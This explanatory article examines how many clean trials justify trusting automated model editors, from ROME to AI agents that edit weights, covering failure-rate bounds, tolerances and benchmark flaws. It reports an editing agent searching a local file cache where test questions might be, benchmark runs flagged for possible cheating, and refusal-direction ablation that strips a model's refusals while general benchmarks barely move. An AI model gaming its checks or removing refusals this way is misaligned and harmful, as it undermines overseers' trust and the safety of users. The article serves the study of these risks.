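# How many clean trials justify trusting an automated model-editing procedure

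## What an automated model editor is and what a clean trial shows

A neural network uses stored numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on example data and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Model editing is a more direct way to change a network after training. Someone names a behaviour to fix or remove, and a procedure overwrites some of the weights to change that behaviour without changing anything else. The procedure is called the editor, and the model it changes is called the target model. The editor is automated if no person picks the new weights.

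*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) defines the model-editing task formally. The original network, with weights $\theta$, computes a function $f_\theta$. A request specifies a set $U$ of inputs and a behaviour $h$ wanted on them. The editor must return new weights $\theta'$ such that $f_{\theta'} \approx h$ on $U$, and $f_{\theta'} \approx f_\theta$ on every input outside $U$. The first condition is fairly easy to test, because whoever made the request knows roughly what $U$ contains. The second covers every other possible input, which is too many to test. So people who want to vouch for an editor run it many times and count how often they find damage in the edited models. The question is how much trust a count of zero justifies.

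### Two kinds of editor

The older kind is a fixed algorithm. A standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to change single facts in a language model. Each layer of such a model contains a small two-step network, and ROME treats the matrix $W$ in the second step as a lookup table that maps a vector representing a subject (the key) to a vector encoding facts about that subject (the value). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME first runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the internal vectors into a key $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model name Paris, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally it replaces $W$ with $W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$, where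 $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and the vector $\Lambda$ is chosen so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$. The added term has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, and of all the changes to $W$ that would insert the new fact, it disturbs the other stored pairs least. Each run changes one fact in one direction, so changing how the model completes a sentence that starts from Seattle and ends at the Space Needle requires a separate edit.

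The newer kind of editor is an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reacts to what they return. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes the language model as replacing the editing algorithm and deciding for itself what to inspect and what to write. The name "weight-space programming" comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a research post that Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT published in November 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without any training. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and make up to 50 requests to run the model on practice problems. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

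That is a startling number, and the explanation is more modest than it looks. Qwen3.5-0.8B is prone to thinking loops, in which it repeats the same few lines until it runs out of room. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from the released logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair reasoning productively and the other going in circles, and took the difference between the model's average internal states on the two. This gave a "loop direction" $u$. It then went to two layers, picked the 64 matrix columns in each that pushed hardest along $u$ on looping text, and changed each column $w_j$ to

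$$w_j - 6\,(u^T w_j)\,u$$

Subtracting once would have removed the push towards looping, so subtracting six times reverses it. Each column holds 1,024 numbers, which gives the total of 131,072 (Barry counts 130,188 that changed). On practice problems, this edit scored 55%, compared with about 9% at baseline and 12.5% for a control edit along a random direction.

The edited model got better at mathematics largely because it finished its answers. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the share of MATH-500 answers hitting the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier also reports that the same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a model that seldom loops, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, add that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control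 how randomly a model picks its next word.

Within each layer, Astra's change has rank one, just like ROME's, so someone looking only at the altered matrix might not be able to tell which kind of editor made it. But ROME follows the same three steps every time, while Astra may take a different route on each attempt. Its best attempt lasted 20.3 hours, of which a service outage took up 4.7, and Astra ran Python 80 times over 158 turns of conversation (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra, given the same mathematics task on the same model three times, produced three different edits, with gains of 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. An agent's failure rate, the probability that one of its edits causes an unwanted change, is therefore an average over all the routes it might take,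 including routes nobody has yet seen it take.

### Why anyone wants this for safety repairs

One practical reason, which Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani give, is that a model may need repair when its original training data are no longer available. Another is that some defects are in the weights themselves. A backdoor, for example, is a harmful behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a hidden trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method that removes backdoors by permanently editing the weights, without training, so nobody has to filter the model's outputs afterwards.

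*FORGE* (2026) points out that editors in the ROME family need both the old fact and the new one, and a defect such as toxicity comes with no such pair. Agents also have an advantage here because they can at least start from a description in ordinary language. Whether they save time or money over conventional retraining is still open; Franzen notes that the MIT team has not established any savings.

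A repair may also damage behavior it was not meant to change. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that the internal direction behind a backdoor correlates strongly with the directions behind refusal, the model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. A crude edit could remove some refusals along with the backdoor, so the method also estimates what refusal depends on and tries to preserve it. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that edit weights, makes the general point that successfully repairing one failure does not guarantee that the model's other capabilities survive.

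### One trial, from request to verdict

A trial is one completed edit of one target model, followed by the full set of checks. *IWIBench* (von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template for the procedure. In this benchmark, one AI model edits another, Google's Gemma 3 4B, and one of the requests is to make the word "saffron" mean a cube.

The editor receives the request, a list of the target model's weight matrices, and some practice examples. It has four tools, which let it read weights, write weights, run the target model on a prompt, and measure the model's numerical response to a given text. It gets 64 turns and 128 tool calls. It then submits a patch, after which it can do nothing more.

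A separate program now loads the original model and the patched model in fresh processes, under identical settings, and puts the same questions to both. The editor was not given these questions. Some test whether the edit made the requested change. For example, when asked how many flat faces a saffron has, the original model answered 3 and an edited one answered 6. Other questions, called controls, test whether ordinary meanings, neighbouring concepts and exact copying of text have stayed the same. A control counts only if the original model got it right, so the original model's mistakes do not count against the edit.

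Editing and checking are worth separating because an editor can misjudge its own work or could find the test questions. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, went further and kept their test questions on a second machine. In one run, an agent searched a file cache on its own machine and read a file there, which did no harm because the test questions were elsewhere. In another, the agent measured a gain of 4.3 percentage points on practice problems it had held back, but accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1% on the private test, which drew on a different set of problems.

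IWIBench multiplies the gain on the request by the share of controls that survive, so an edit that breaks one control in a hundred keeps 99% of its reward. That is reasonable for ranking editors, but counting failures requires a yes or no for each trial. Testers must therefore set a tolerance beforehand for how much an edit may change outside the request. The Qwen repair shows that this takes some thought. The request concerned mathematics, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. That improvement is presumably welcome, but a tolerance that limits differences in either direction would fail the edit.

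A trial can count as clean only if the editor changed the model. In six of the 16 attempts in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the agent kept the original weights, and an unchanged model passes every control. An editor that often keeps the original weights may well be prudent, but counting those attempts as clean trials would inflate its record.

The other caution is that a clean trial means only that the checks found no unwanted change, so the result depends on the checks as much as on the edit. Meng and colleagues observed that questions about randomly chosen unrelated facts are poor at detecting damage, because the damage tends to fall on closely related subjects. An edit could therefore pass a trial that tests only unrelated facts but fail one that tests closely related subjects.

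### Three hundred clean edits

Suppose a company offers an editor for safety repairs and cites its test record. The company has run the editor 50 times on each of six target models, starting each time from a fresh copy of the original weights, and has put every edited model through the full set of checks. All 300 trials were clean. If someone wants to run the editor on their own model, what can they justifiably conclude from this record?

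A record of clean trials is evidence against a high failure rate, but it does not show that the rate is zero. An editor that causes an unwanted change once in 1,000 edits would probably get through 300 trials without causing one. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the trials are independent.

Trials are independent if, given the failure rate, the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. If we run ROME 50 times on the same model with the same fact and random seed, it will make the same edit each time. If the first trial is clean, the other 49 will be too, so the 50 trials provide only as much evidence as one. The company's record is surely better than that, but it has a milder form of the same problem. Fifty edits share each target model, and if something about that model makes it unusually easy to edit cleanly, all 50 edits are more likely to be clean.

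In Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tests, Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83%. Because many instances came from the same generator, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole families of tasks, which gave an interval from 75% to 91%. Treating all 1,461 instances as independent would have given roughly 81% to 85%, an interval a quarter as wide, and a reader could not have told from the results alone that it was too narrow.

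Assume for the moment that the 300 trials are independent and that the checks miss nothing. Then the chance of a perfectly clean record is easy to work out for any failure rate one cares to suppose:

| Supposed failure rate | Chance that all 300 trials are clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

In such a table, the chance of a record as clean as the real one falls as the failure rate rises. The rate at which that chance reaches 5% is the 95% upper confidence bound. Here it is about 1%, and the rule of three, a shortcut derived later, gives almost the same figure. Higher rates remain possible, but they would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time.

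The 95% describes the method. If someone tested many editors this way and calculated an upper bound on each one's failure rate, the bound would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The calculation assumes a failure rate and gives the probability of the observed record. It therefore doesn't show, as people tend to say, that there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. To work out from the record how likely the failure rate is to be low, the user also needs to know something about editors in general.

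Suppose 1,000 editors each undergo 300 trials. Nine hundred of them cause an unwanted change in one edit out of 100, and the other 100 do so in one out of 1,000. About 44 of the worse editors and 74 of the better ones will have no failures. A user who picks an editor with a clean record therefore has a 63% chance of getting one whose failure rate is below 1%. If 900 of the editors were the better kind and 100 the worse, that chance would be above 99%. The 300 clean trials and the 95% bound of about 1% are the same in both cases. The chances differ because the mix of editors differs, and one editor's trials cannot reveal that mix.

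## Defining an unwanted change and setting the failure rate to demonstrate

Almost every edit changes some answers it was not meant to change, so "no change at all" cannot be the standard. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B tools to edit its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but of 3,920 pairs of answers, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 were right only without it. If losing any correct answer made an edit a failure, nearly every editor would have a failure rate close to 100%.

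*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes at least one exception, in which an agent adds new components to a model behind gates that stay at exactly zero unless a trigger appears in the text. On unrelated text, the model computes what it computed before. For an edit like that, a tester could reasonably demand no change wherever the trigger is absent. Other edits need a tolerance for how much worse the edited model may do, and on which tasks. Testers should set it before seeing results, because someone who has already seen a three-point drop will be tempted to accept it.

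### What the tolerance should limit

The tolerance has to define where the request ends, which is not always obvious. If the request is to make a model answer in French by default, a French answer to an English question is what the user wanted, but a French answer to someone who explicitly asked for English is damage. The controls that von Csefalvay and colleagues wrote for IWIBench cover both sides of that boundary, with questions on general and neighbouring subjects and a group of prompts that explicitly ask the model to depart from its new default.

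The tolerance should limit changes in behaviour, because the size of the change to the weights is a poor guide to damage. Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B several times. In each of two cases, the original model had got 11 of 150 test answers right. After an edit to 1,019 weights, the model got six of those 11 wrong, and after an edit to 51,892,555 weights it got nine wrong, although both edits raised the total number of correct answers. A repair can also restore a model's behaviour but leave its weights some way from the original. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, therefore measure recovery of the task, distance from the original weights and preservation of other behaviour separately.

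In *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?*, Golnari and Sanei (2026) had one language model propose edits to reorganise another's internal representations. They accepted an edit only if it stayed within fixed numerical limits. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 2% per edit and 5% over all the edits to a model. They also limited the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved. They treated this limit as a budget, since an edit that changes a layer's representations is bound to change the output somewhat.

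The 5% limit on perplexity increases applied to 24 "guard" sentences, which helped decide which edits to keep. In the six main runs with a language model as editor, all six edited models met the limit on those sentences. On 476 other sentences, their perplexity rose by 6.5% to 8.7%, so all six would have failed. This is roughly what one should expect when the same test is used both to select the edits and to check them, and it is another reason to keep editing and checking separate.

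The limit on total unwanted change matters too, because small changes add up. In the running example, each of the 300 edits started from a fresh copy of the original weights. A user who plans to apply 20 edits in sequence to one model needs a tolerance for the total unwanted change and trials that apply edits in the same way.

### Separating the edit from the noise

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. Giving the edited and unedited models the same prompts and seeds removes some, but not all, of the luck from the comparison. Sato ran the unedited model twice on the same server with the same problems and seeds, and 14 of 300 runs came out differently. Fan and colleagues also saw pairs of answers begin alike and then diverge. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one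 the model chooses, and everything after that word may change.

This makes lost answers hard to interpret. Before its best edit, Fan and colleagues' model made a much gentler one, which removed 5% of a single direction from two matrices. That edit gained 289 answers and lost 247. The best edit, which altered 48 layers, lost only 182. The gentler edit is unlikely to have done more damage, and most of its 247 losses were probably luck.

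To measure how large a difference arises when nothing has changed, the tester repeatedly compares the unedited model with itself. Each time, the tester takes two runs of the model, treats one as if it came from an edited model, and applies the full set of checks and the tolerance. This takes little compute, since nobody has to run the editor. If the unedited model often fails the checks, either the tolerance is too tight or there are too few prompts.

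A standard error gives a quick idea of which it is. For each of $k$ prompts, let $d_i$ be the edited model's share of correct answers minus the unedited model's share. The estimated change is the average $\bar d$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{k(k-1)}}$$

Fan and colleagues checked several edits on 256 problems with two answers each and got a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With that much noise, an edit that changed nothing would show a drop of more than one point about one time in five. Checking edits against a one-point tolerance would therefore require a much bigger test.

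False alarms make a perfectly clean record hard to achieve. If the checks wrongly fail a harmless edit just 1% of the time, even a flawless editor has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). To reduce false alarms, testers can use more prompts, widen the tolerance, or repeat any suspicious result with new seeds. Fan and colleagues ran such repeats on problems that only one of the two models had solved in both of two runs. With 16 new seeds, 18 of the 20 gains and all five losses held up. Testers should also decide in advance when to repeat a trial, because a repeat gives real damage another chance to go undetected.

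Von Csefalvay and colleagues avoided most of the noise by turning off random sampling, so that the model always picked the most likely word. They could then count every control that the model lost after the edit, without subtracting the controls that the edit happened to fix. With random sampling, some losses are due to chance, so testers have to subtract gains from losses within each ability. They should not subtract across abilities, because getting better at mathematics does not make up for no longer refusing harmful requests.

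### Grading the damage

Some failures are much worse than others, so a record that counts each as one failure leaves out most of what a user would want to know. When Fan and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3.5-9B the same task, it submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and every answer was garbled text that ran to the length limit. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have shown a loss. In a much milder case, Astra edited Gemma 3 4B to name Intel's current chief executive and noted that the edit might affect answers about previous ones.

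A simple scheme grades unwanted changes as severe, serious or minor. A change is severe if the model stops working or loses a safety behaviour such as refusal, serious if the model gets measurably worse at a whole ability outside the request, and minor if it gets a few related facts wrong. Each grade has its own tolerance and failure count, and a severe change also counts towards the milder grades. A small drop in refusals is probably severe even if the same drop in trivia accuracy would not matter, particularly for an editor sold for safety repairs.

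### One edit is one trial

Each edit counts as one trial, even if hundreds of prompts are used to check the edited model. Results on those prompts are not independent, because one bad edit can break dozens of them together. IWIBench, for example, has 30 editing tasks on Gemma 3 4B, with 2,288 controls that the model answered correctly before editing. With GLM 5.3 as the editor, all 2,288 answers stayed correct. If each control were a trial, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.13% on the failure rate. But GLM 5.3 made at most 30 edits, and 30 clean trials give a bound of about 10%.

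The same problem affects the better editors' results. Astra kept 2,268 of the controls, a loss of 0.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning effort kept 2,222, a loss of 2.9%. These percentages aren't failure rates, because they count lost controls rather than failed edits. Going by the total alone, Astra's 20 lost controls could all have come from one edit or from 20 different edits. If a single lost control counts as an unwanted change, Astra failed on between 3% and 67% of the tasks. Von Csefalvay and colleagues give the losses per editor and mention only a few individual edits, such as one by Astra that suppressed certain words and kept all 66 of its controls. Reports of such results should say how many edits lost no controls.

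Statistical uncertainty must also be calculated edit by edit. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), a study of edits to an image generator, does this in one analysis by resampling whole edits with their prompts kept together, much as Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani resampled whole families of tasks.

### Edits that do nothing

GLM 5.3 had a perfect record on the controls because it changed very little. In 28 of the 30 tasks, the number of target successes, meaning correct responses on the requested behaviour, stayed the same. One of the other two tasks improved and one got worse, and the total fell from 104 to 85 out of 551. GLM 5.3 made 84 tool calls over the whole benchmark, against Astra's 561. Making no edits would also have preserved every control, and would have kept the target total at 104.

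Good editors sometimes change nothing, which can be the right choice. Astra left the number of target successes unchanged in 11 of the 30 tasks. Bolla and colleagues let their editor return the model unedited. Fan and colleagues told theirs to submit nothing if no edit met the goal, and Qwen3.5-27B withdrew in five of its first eight sessions under their final procedure. These withdrawals can't count as clean trials, and neither can the unchanged models in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

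An edit that doesn't make the requested change shouldn't count as clean either. If it also does damage, the tester should normally count it as a failure, unless users will test for the requested change themselves and discard edits that lack it, because the damage then never reaches them. The tester also needs a rule for crashes. *WeightBench*, the other relevant benchmark from November 2026, repeats a run only when the infrastructure failed, and gives a score of zero to a run that ends without a valid submission.

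The record should still report how many attempts fell into each of these groups. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) finds that finished runs match fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a model further, but that one editor falls below it when unfinished runs are counted. If the company in the running example needed 500 attempts to get its 300 edits, the editor may have withdrawn from the difficult requests. The 300 clean trials would then give a user little evidence about how it handles such requests.

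Withdrawals also raise the question of what exactly the trials are testing. In two of the five sessions that ended in withdrawal, Qwen3.5-27B withdrew its edit after seeing the result of a final check on reserved problems. If users get that check along with the editor, it is part of the editor and belongs in the trials. If the company ran it only during testing, users will get a riskier editor than the one the company tested.

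### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Benchmarks deal with do-nothing editors by combining success and damage in one score. In *WeightBench* the score is

$$S = S^+ \cdot e^{-\alpha D} \cdot (1 - 0.1\,u) \cdot (1 - 0.1\,c)$$

where $S^+$ is the gain on the task, $D$ is the drop in performance on other tests, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. The constant $\alpha$ is about 2.23, which makes a 10% drop elsewhere cut the score by 20%. An editor that does nothing to repair a model gains nothing and scores zero. Improvements elsewhere do not offset losses, since $D$ cannot go below zero.

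As with IWIBench's reward, you cannot recover a failure rate from this score. Suppose two editors always achieve the full gain at negligible cost, and both have an average score of 0.978. The first causes a 1% drop every time. The second causes no damage in 39 edits out of 40 and destroys the model in the fortieth ($D = 1$). With a tolerance of 2%, the first has a failure rate of zero and the second has a failure rate of 2.5%, all of it in the severe grade.

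Low scores are just as ambiguous, because an edit with no gain scores zero whether it left everything else intact or severely damaged the model. *WeightBench* also gives zero to runs that its audit flags for possible cheating until a person reviews them, and at publication nobody had reviewed any of the 39 flagged runs. To estimate a failure rate, a tester would have to compare each edit's value of $D$ with the tolerance.

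### From planned use to a claimed rate

Once "failure" has a definition, the tester has to decide how low a failure rate to demonstrate. This depends on how much editing the user plans to do. Let $m$ be the number of future edits, and let $\delta$ be the chance the user will tolerate that at least one of them causes an unwanted change. If edits fail independently with probability $p$, the chance that none of the $m$ edits fails is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to $1-\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives the claimed rate:

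$$p_0 = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m} \approx \frac{\delta}{m}$$

For 1,000 edits and a tolerated 5% chance that at least one fails, $p_0$ is about 0.005%, or one failure in roughly 19,500 edits. The shortcut $\delta/m$ is slightly stricter than the exact formula. It works even when edits do not fail independently, because the chance that at least one of $m$ edits fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, which is $m \times \delta/m = \delta$.

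The number $m$ should include every edit whose damage the person setting the standard would have to answer for. A customer might plan 20 edits, while the company that sells the editor to 500 such customers is looking at 10,000. The choice of $\delta$ is a judgement about harm, and it can differ between grades. For minor changes it may make more sense to accept a certain number than to insist on none. Someone planning 1,000 edits might choose these limits:

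| Grade of change | What the user accepts over 1,000 edits | Claimed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1% chance of any | 0.001% |
| Serious | 5% chance of any | 0.005% |
| Minor | 10 on average | 1% |

The company's 300 clean edits put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, which is enough only for the last row. At that rate, a user making 1,000 edits should expect about ten unwanted changes and would almost certainly get at least one. To keep the chance of any unwanted change to 5%, the user could make only five edits. The middle row requires a bound about 200 times lower, which takes more than 58,000 clean trials.

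## How often model edits have had side effects

One group has tested an editor on more than 58,000 edits. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert 21,919 false facts, one at a time, into each of three language models, restoring the original weights before each edit. Of these 65,757 edits, 183 wrecked the model. Most studies of side effects report only an average loss on benchmarks, but this count gives a failure rate directly.

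### Gradual decline and sudden collapse in 2024

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editors to three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, then tested the models on eight tasks, including reasoning, summarising and question answering. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, which alters the neurons it associates with a fact, cut LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. Gu and colleagues attributed the harm to the size of the changes to the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits 73% had.

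Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how many successive edits a model could take before it degraded. On Llama2-7B, most editing methods did little harm with fewer than 20 edits, but some degraded the model rapidly at around 100. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested answered everything with an empty string or random characters. Scores on two safety-related tests, of truthfulness and of recognising toxic text, fell after a few dozen edits. With many methods, these scores rose again at 100 edits, and Li and colleagues suspect this was because the model was so badly damaged by then.

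Both studies mainly describe what repeated editing does to one model. The count by Yang and colleagues is much more useful for estimating how often a single edit fails. They defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000 on 50 ordinary sentences, on which the original models scored between 37 and 68. The worst edit to GPT-J lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, which is close to guessing. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero.

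| Model edited with ROME | Edits that collapsed it | Rate | Chance that 300 such edits include no collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 77 of 21,919 | 0.35% | 35% |
| GPT-J | 85 of 21,919 | 0.39% | 31% |
| Llama2-7b | 21 of 21,919 | 0.10% | 75% |

A company selling this version of ROME could easily have had 300 clean trials even though about one edit in 260 would destroy a customer's copy of GPT-J.

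ROME had been public for about two years by then. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations missed the collapses because they used samples or averages. If 0.39% of edits take GPT-J's LAMBADA score from 61% to zero and the rest leave it unchanged, the average falls by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### A bug that only some requests triggered

Two groups independently traced the collapses to ROME's code. The change that ROME is supposed to make to the matrix $W$ is

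$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's averaged key, as before. The released code used this averaged key in some places and the key of the bare subject, with nothing in front of it, in others. Usually the two are similar. But the first word of a prompt has no earlier words to draw on, and in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J its key looks quite different from the average. The denominator then comes out close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the denominator for GPT-J averaged 12.78 in normal edits and 0.04 in the edits that caused collapse.

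This failure did not occur in Llama2-7b because a special marker starts every input, so the subject never comes first. The model's 21 collapses involved subjects ending in a full stop, such as names with "Jr.", and nobody has explained these collapses.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses in all three models. On the requests that had broken GPT-J, the highest perplexity after an edit fell from 25,909 to 52, compared with 49 for the unedited model. But on the requests that had broken GPT-2-XL, only 5% of the corrected edits took effect when the subject came first in the prompt, although all of them did when random text preceded it. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with their own corrected version of ROME and saw a gradual decline but no sudden collapse.

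Only certain requests triggered the bug, so the failure rate depended heavily on which requests were tested. Yang and colleagues also ran ROME on GPT-J with a second dataset, ZsRE, whose test set has 10,000 facts, and found no collapses. This is probably because ZsRE phrases its prompts as questions, so the subject seldom comes first. They then had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 requests like the ones that had caused collapses, each starting with a common one-word subject. When ROME applied these to GPT-2-XL, 469 of them collapsed the model. ROME's failure rate on GPT-2-XL was therefore 0.35% on one set of requests and 34% on another.

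Clean trials on one dataset can understate the risk on another. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean trials on ZsRE would have put the upper bound on GPT-J's collapse rate at 0.03%, but the rate on the other dataset was about 13 times that. Switching from GPT-2-XL to GPT-J would not have helped much, since, going by the published totals, 76 of the 77 requests that collapsed GPT-2-XL also collapsed GPT-J.

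### Damage to neighbouring facts

Even with the bug fixed, ROME disturbs facts it was not asked to change. For an input with key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W\,k = \Lambda\,(k_*^T C^{-1} k)$$

The part in brackets is a single number that measures the overlap between $k$ and the edited subject's key. The change is zero only if that number is exactly zero, which almost never happens by chance. Another fact about the same subject has nearly the same key, so it gets nearly the full change.

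Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested ROME edits on small models trained only on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. Each fact linked two of 200 entities by one of 50 relations. After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for 17% to 57% of the other facts about the same subject, depending on the model, and for at least 99% of facts that shared only the relation.

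Editing well-connected subjects did the most damage. In models that had learned a network where a few entities have many connections, as in real-world knowledge, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the accuracy lost by editing it was between 0.82 and 0.94. Other facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. These are toy models that read three-word sentences, so I don't expect the percentages to carry over to a commercial model. The general pattern probably does, since it follows from the formula, and it means that trials on obscure subjects will make an editor look safer than it is.

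The same overlap also causes problems between edits. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) edited several facts about one subject, such as a basketball player's team and then his citizenship. With ROME and two related editors, later edits interfered with earlier ones because the keys were almost identical. COUNTERFACT, the dataset behind the 21,919 edits, averages only 1.1 facts per subject, too few to study this effect, so Duan and colleagues built a new dataset with 4.9. In their pilot experiment, editing more facts per subject made the edits less successful but had little effect on the model's general performance, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The 300 trials in the running example would not have revealed it either, since each began with a fresh copy of the original weights.

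An edit may also leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that picks out a small set of the edited weights. Applying it reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and more than 70% of held-out edits (MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once). The mask works by removing excessive attention in the model's later layers. The researchers conclude that these edits suppress knowledge instead of overwriting it, and that this is why related facts fail to update. After a safety repair, a later edit or further training might bring the old behaviour back, which a trial that ends right after the edit could not detect.

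### Why the usual scores miss damage

Researchers usually measure side effects with a score called locality or specificity, based on questions that the edit should not affect. This score can be badly wrong about individual edits. Yang and colleagues give two examples from GPT-2-XL. An edit about who makes a product called Motion scored a perfect 1, but perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy was barely above chance. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto scored 0, although perplexity and PIQA accuracy had hardly changed.

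*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the reasons why locality scores can miss side effects. One common version of the score measures only how often the edited model gives the old answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one, so the model can shift towards a third answer without lowering the score. After MEMIT wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) changed on 23% of the test questions. On the ZsRE dataset, a different version of the score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, even though the most likely next token changed on 56% of questions.

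Part of the problem is that these scores compare the edited model with an answer key instead of with the original model. On a sample of 2,000 ZsRE questions, the unedited Llama model agreed with the key only 33% of the time, so a wrong answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit caused the error. IWIBench avoids this by counting only the controls that the original model got right.

The 23% and 56% show how much can change while the usual score stays the same, but they are not failure rates, because a different first word may begin an equally good answer. All 2,000 facts also went in as one batch, which makes one trial. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on two datasets, the usual scores gave almost unrelated rankings (an average rank correlation of 0.10). Comparing each edited model with its original gave much more consistent rankings (0.82).

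Single edits have a similar problem. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, asked models the same question in several wordings, sampled several answers to each wording, and measured how much the answers varied before and after an edit. They tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later, related method, in 24 combinations of editor, model and dataset. Variation increased in all 24, by 12% to 86%.

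In one example, a model was edited to output that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. When asked whether his teammate Steph Curry had ever changed teams, the model credited Curry with a championship at the Toronto Raptors, a team he never played for. The edit still received a perfect locality score of 1.0. According to Gu and colleagues, such scores typically check only the first token of the answer, and the mistake came later.

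People also rated answers to 20 edited questions and related ones from 0 to 5. With ROME, the average rating on the edited questions fell from 3.05 to 2.40, and ratings on the related questions fell by similar amounts. The sample is small, and these figures are again averages. We should also expect some extra variation when an edit contradicts everything else the model has learned about a subject.

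### Steering and narrow fine-tuning

Most of this evidence is about edits that change facts, but the editor in the running example repairs safety problems. The closest evidence on safety repairs comes from two other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state, or removes a direction from it, while the model runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. When they made the same change permanently in the weights, scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, although truthfulness scores fell. A tester who ran only general benchmarks could therefore have passed a model that had largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

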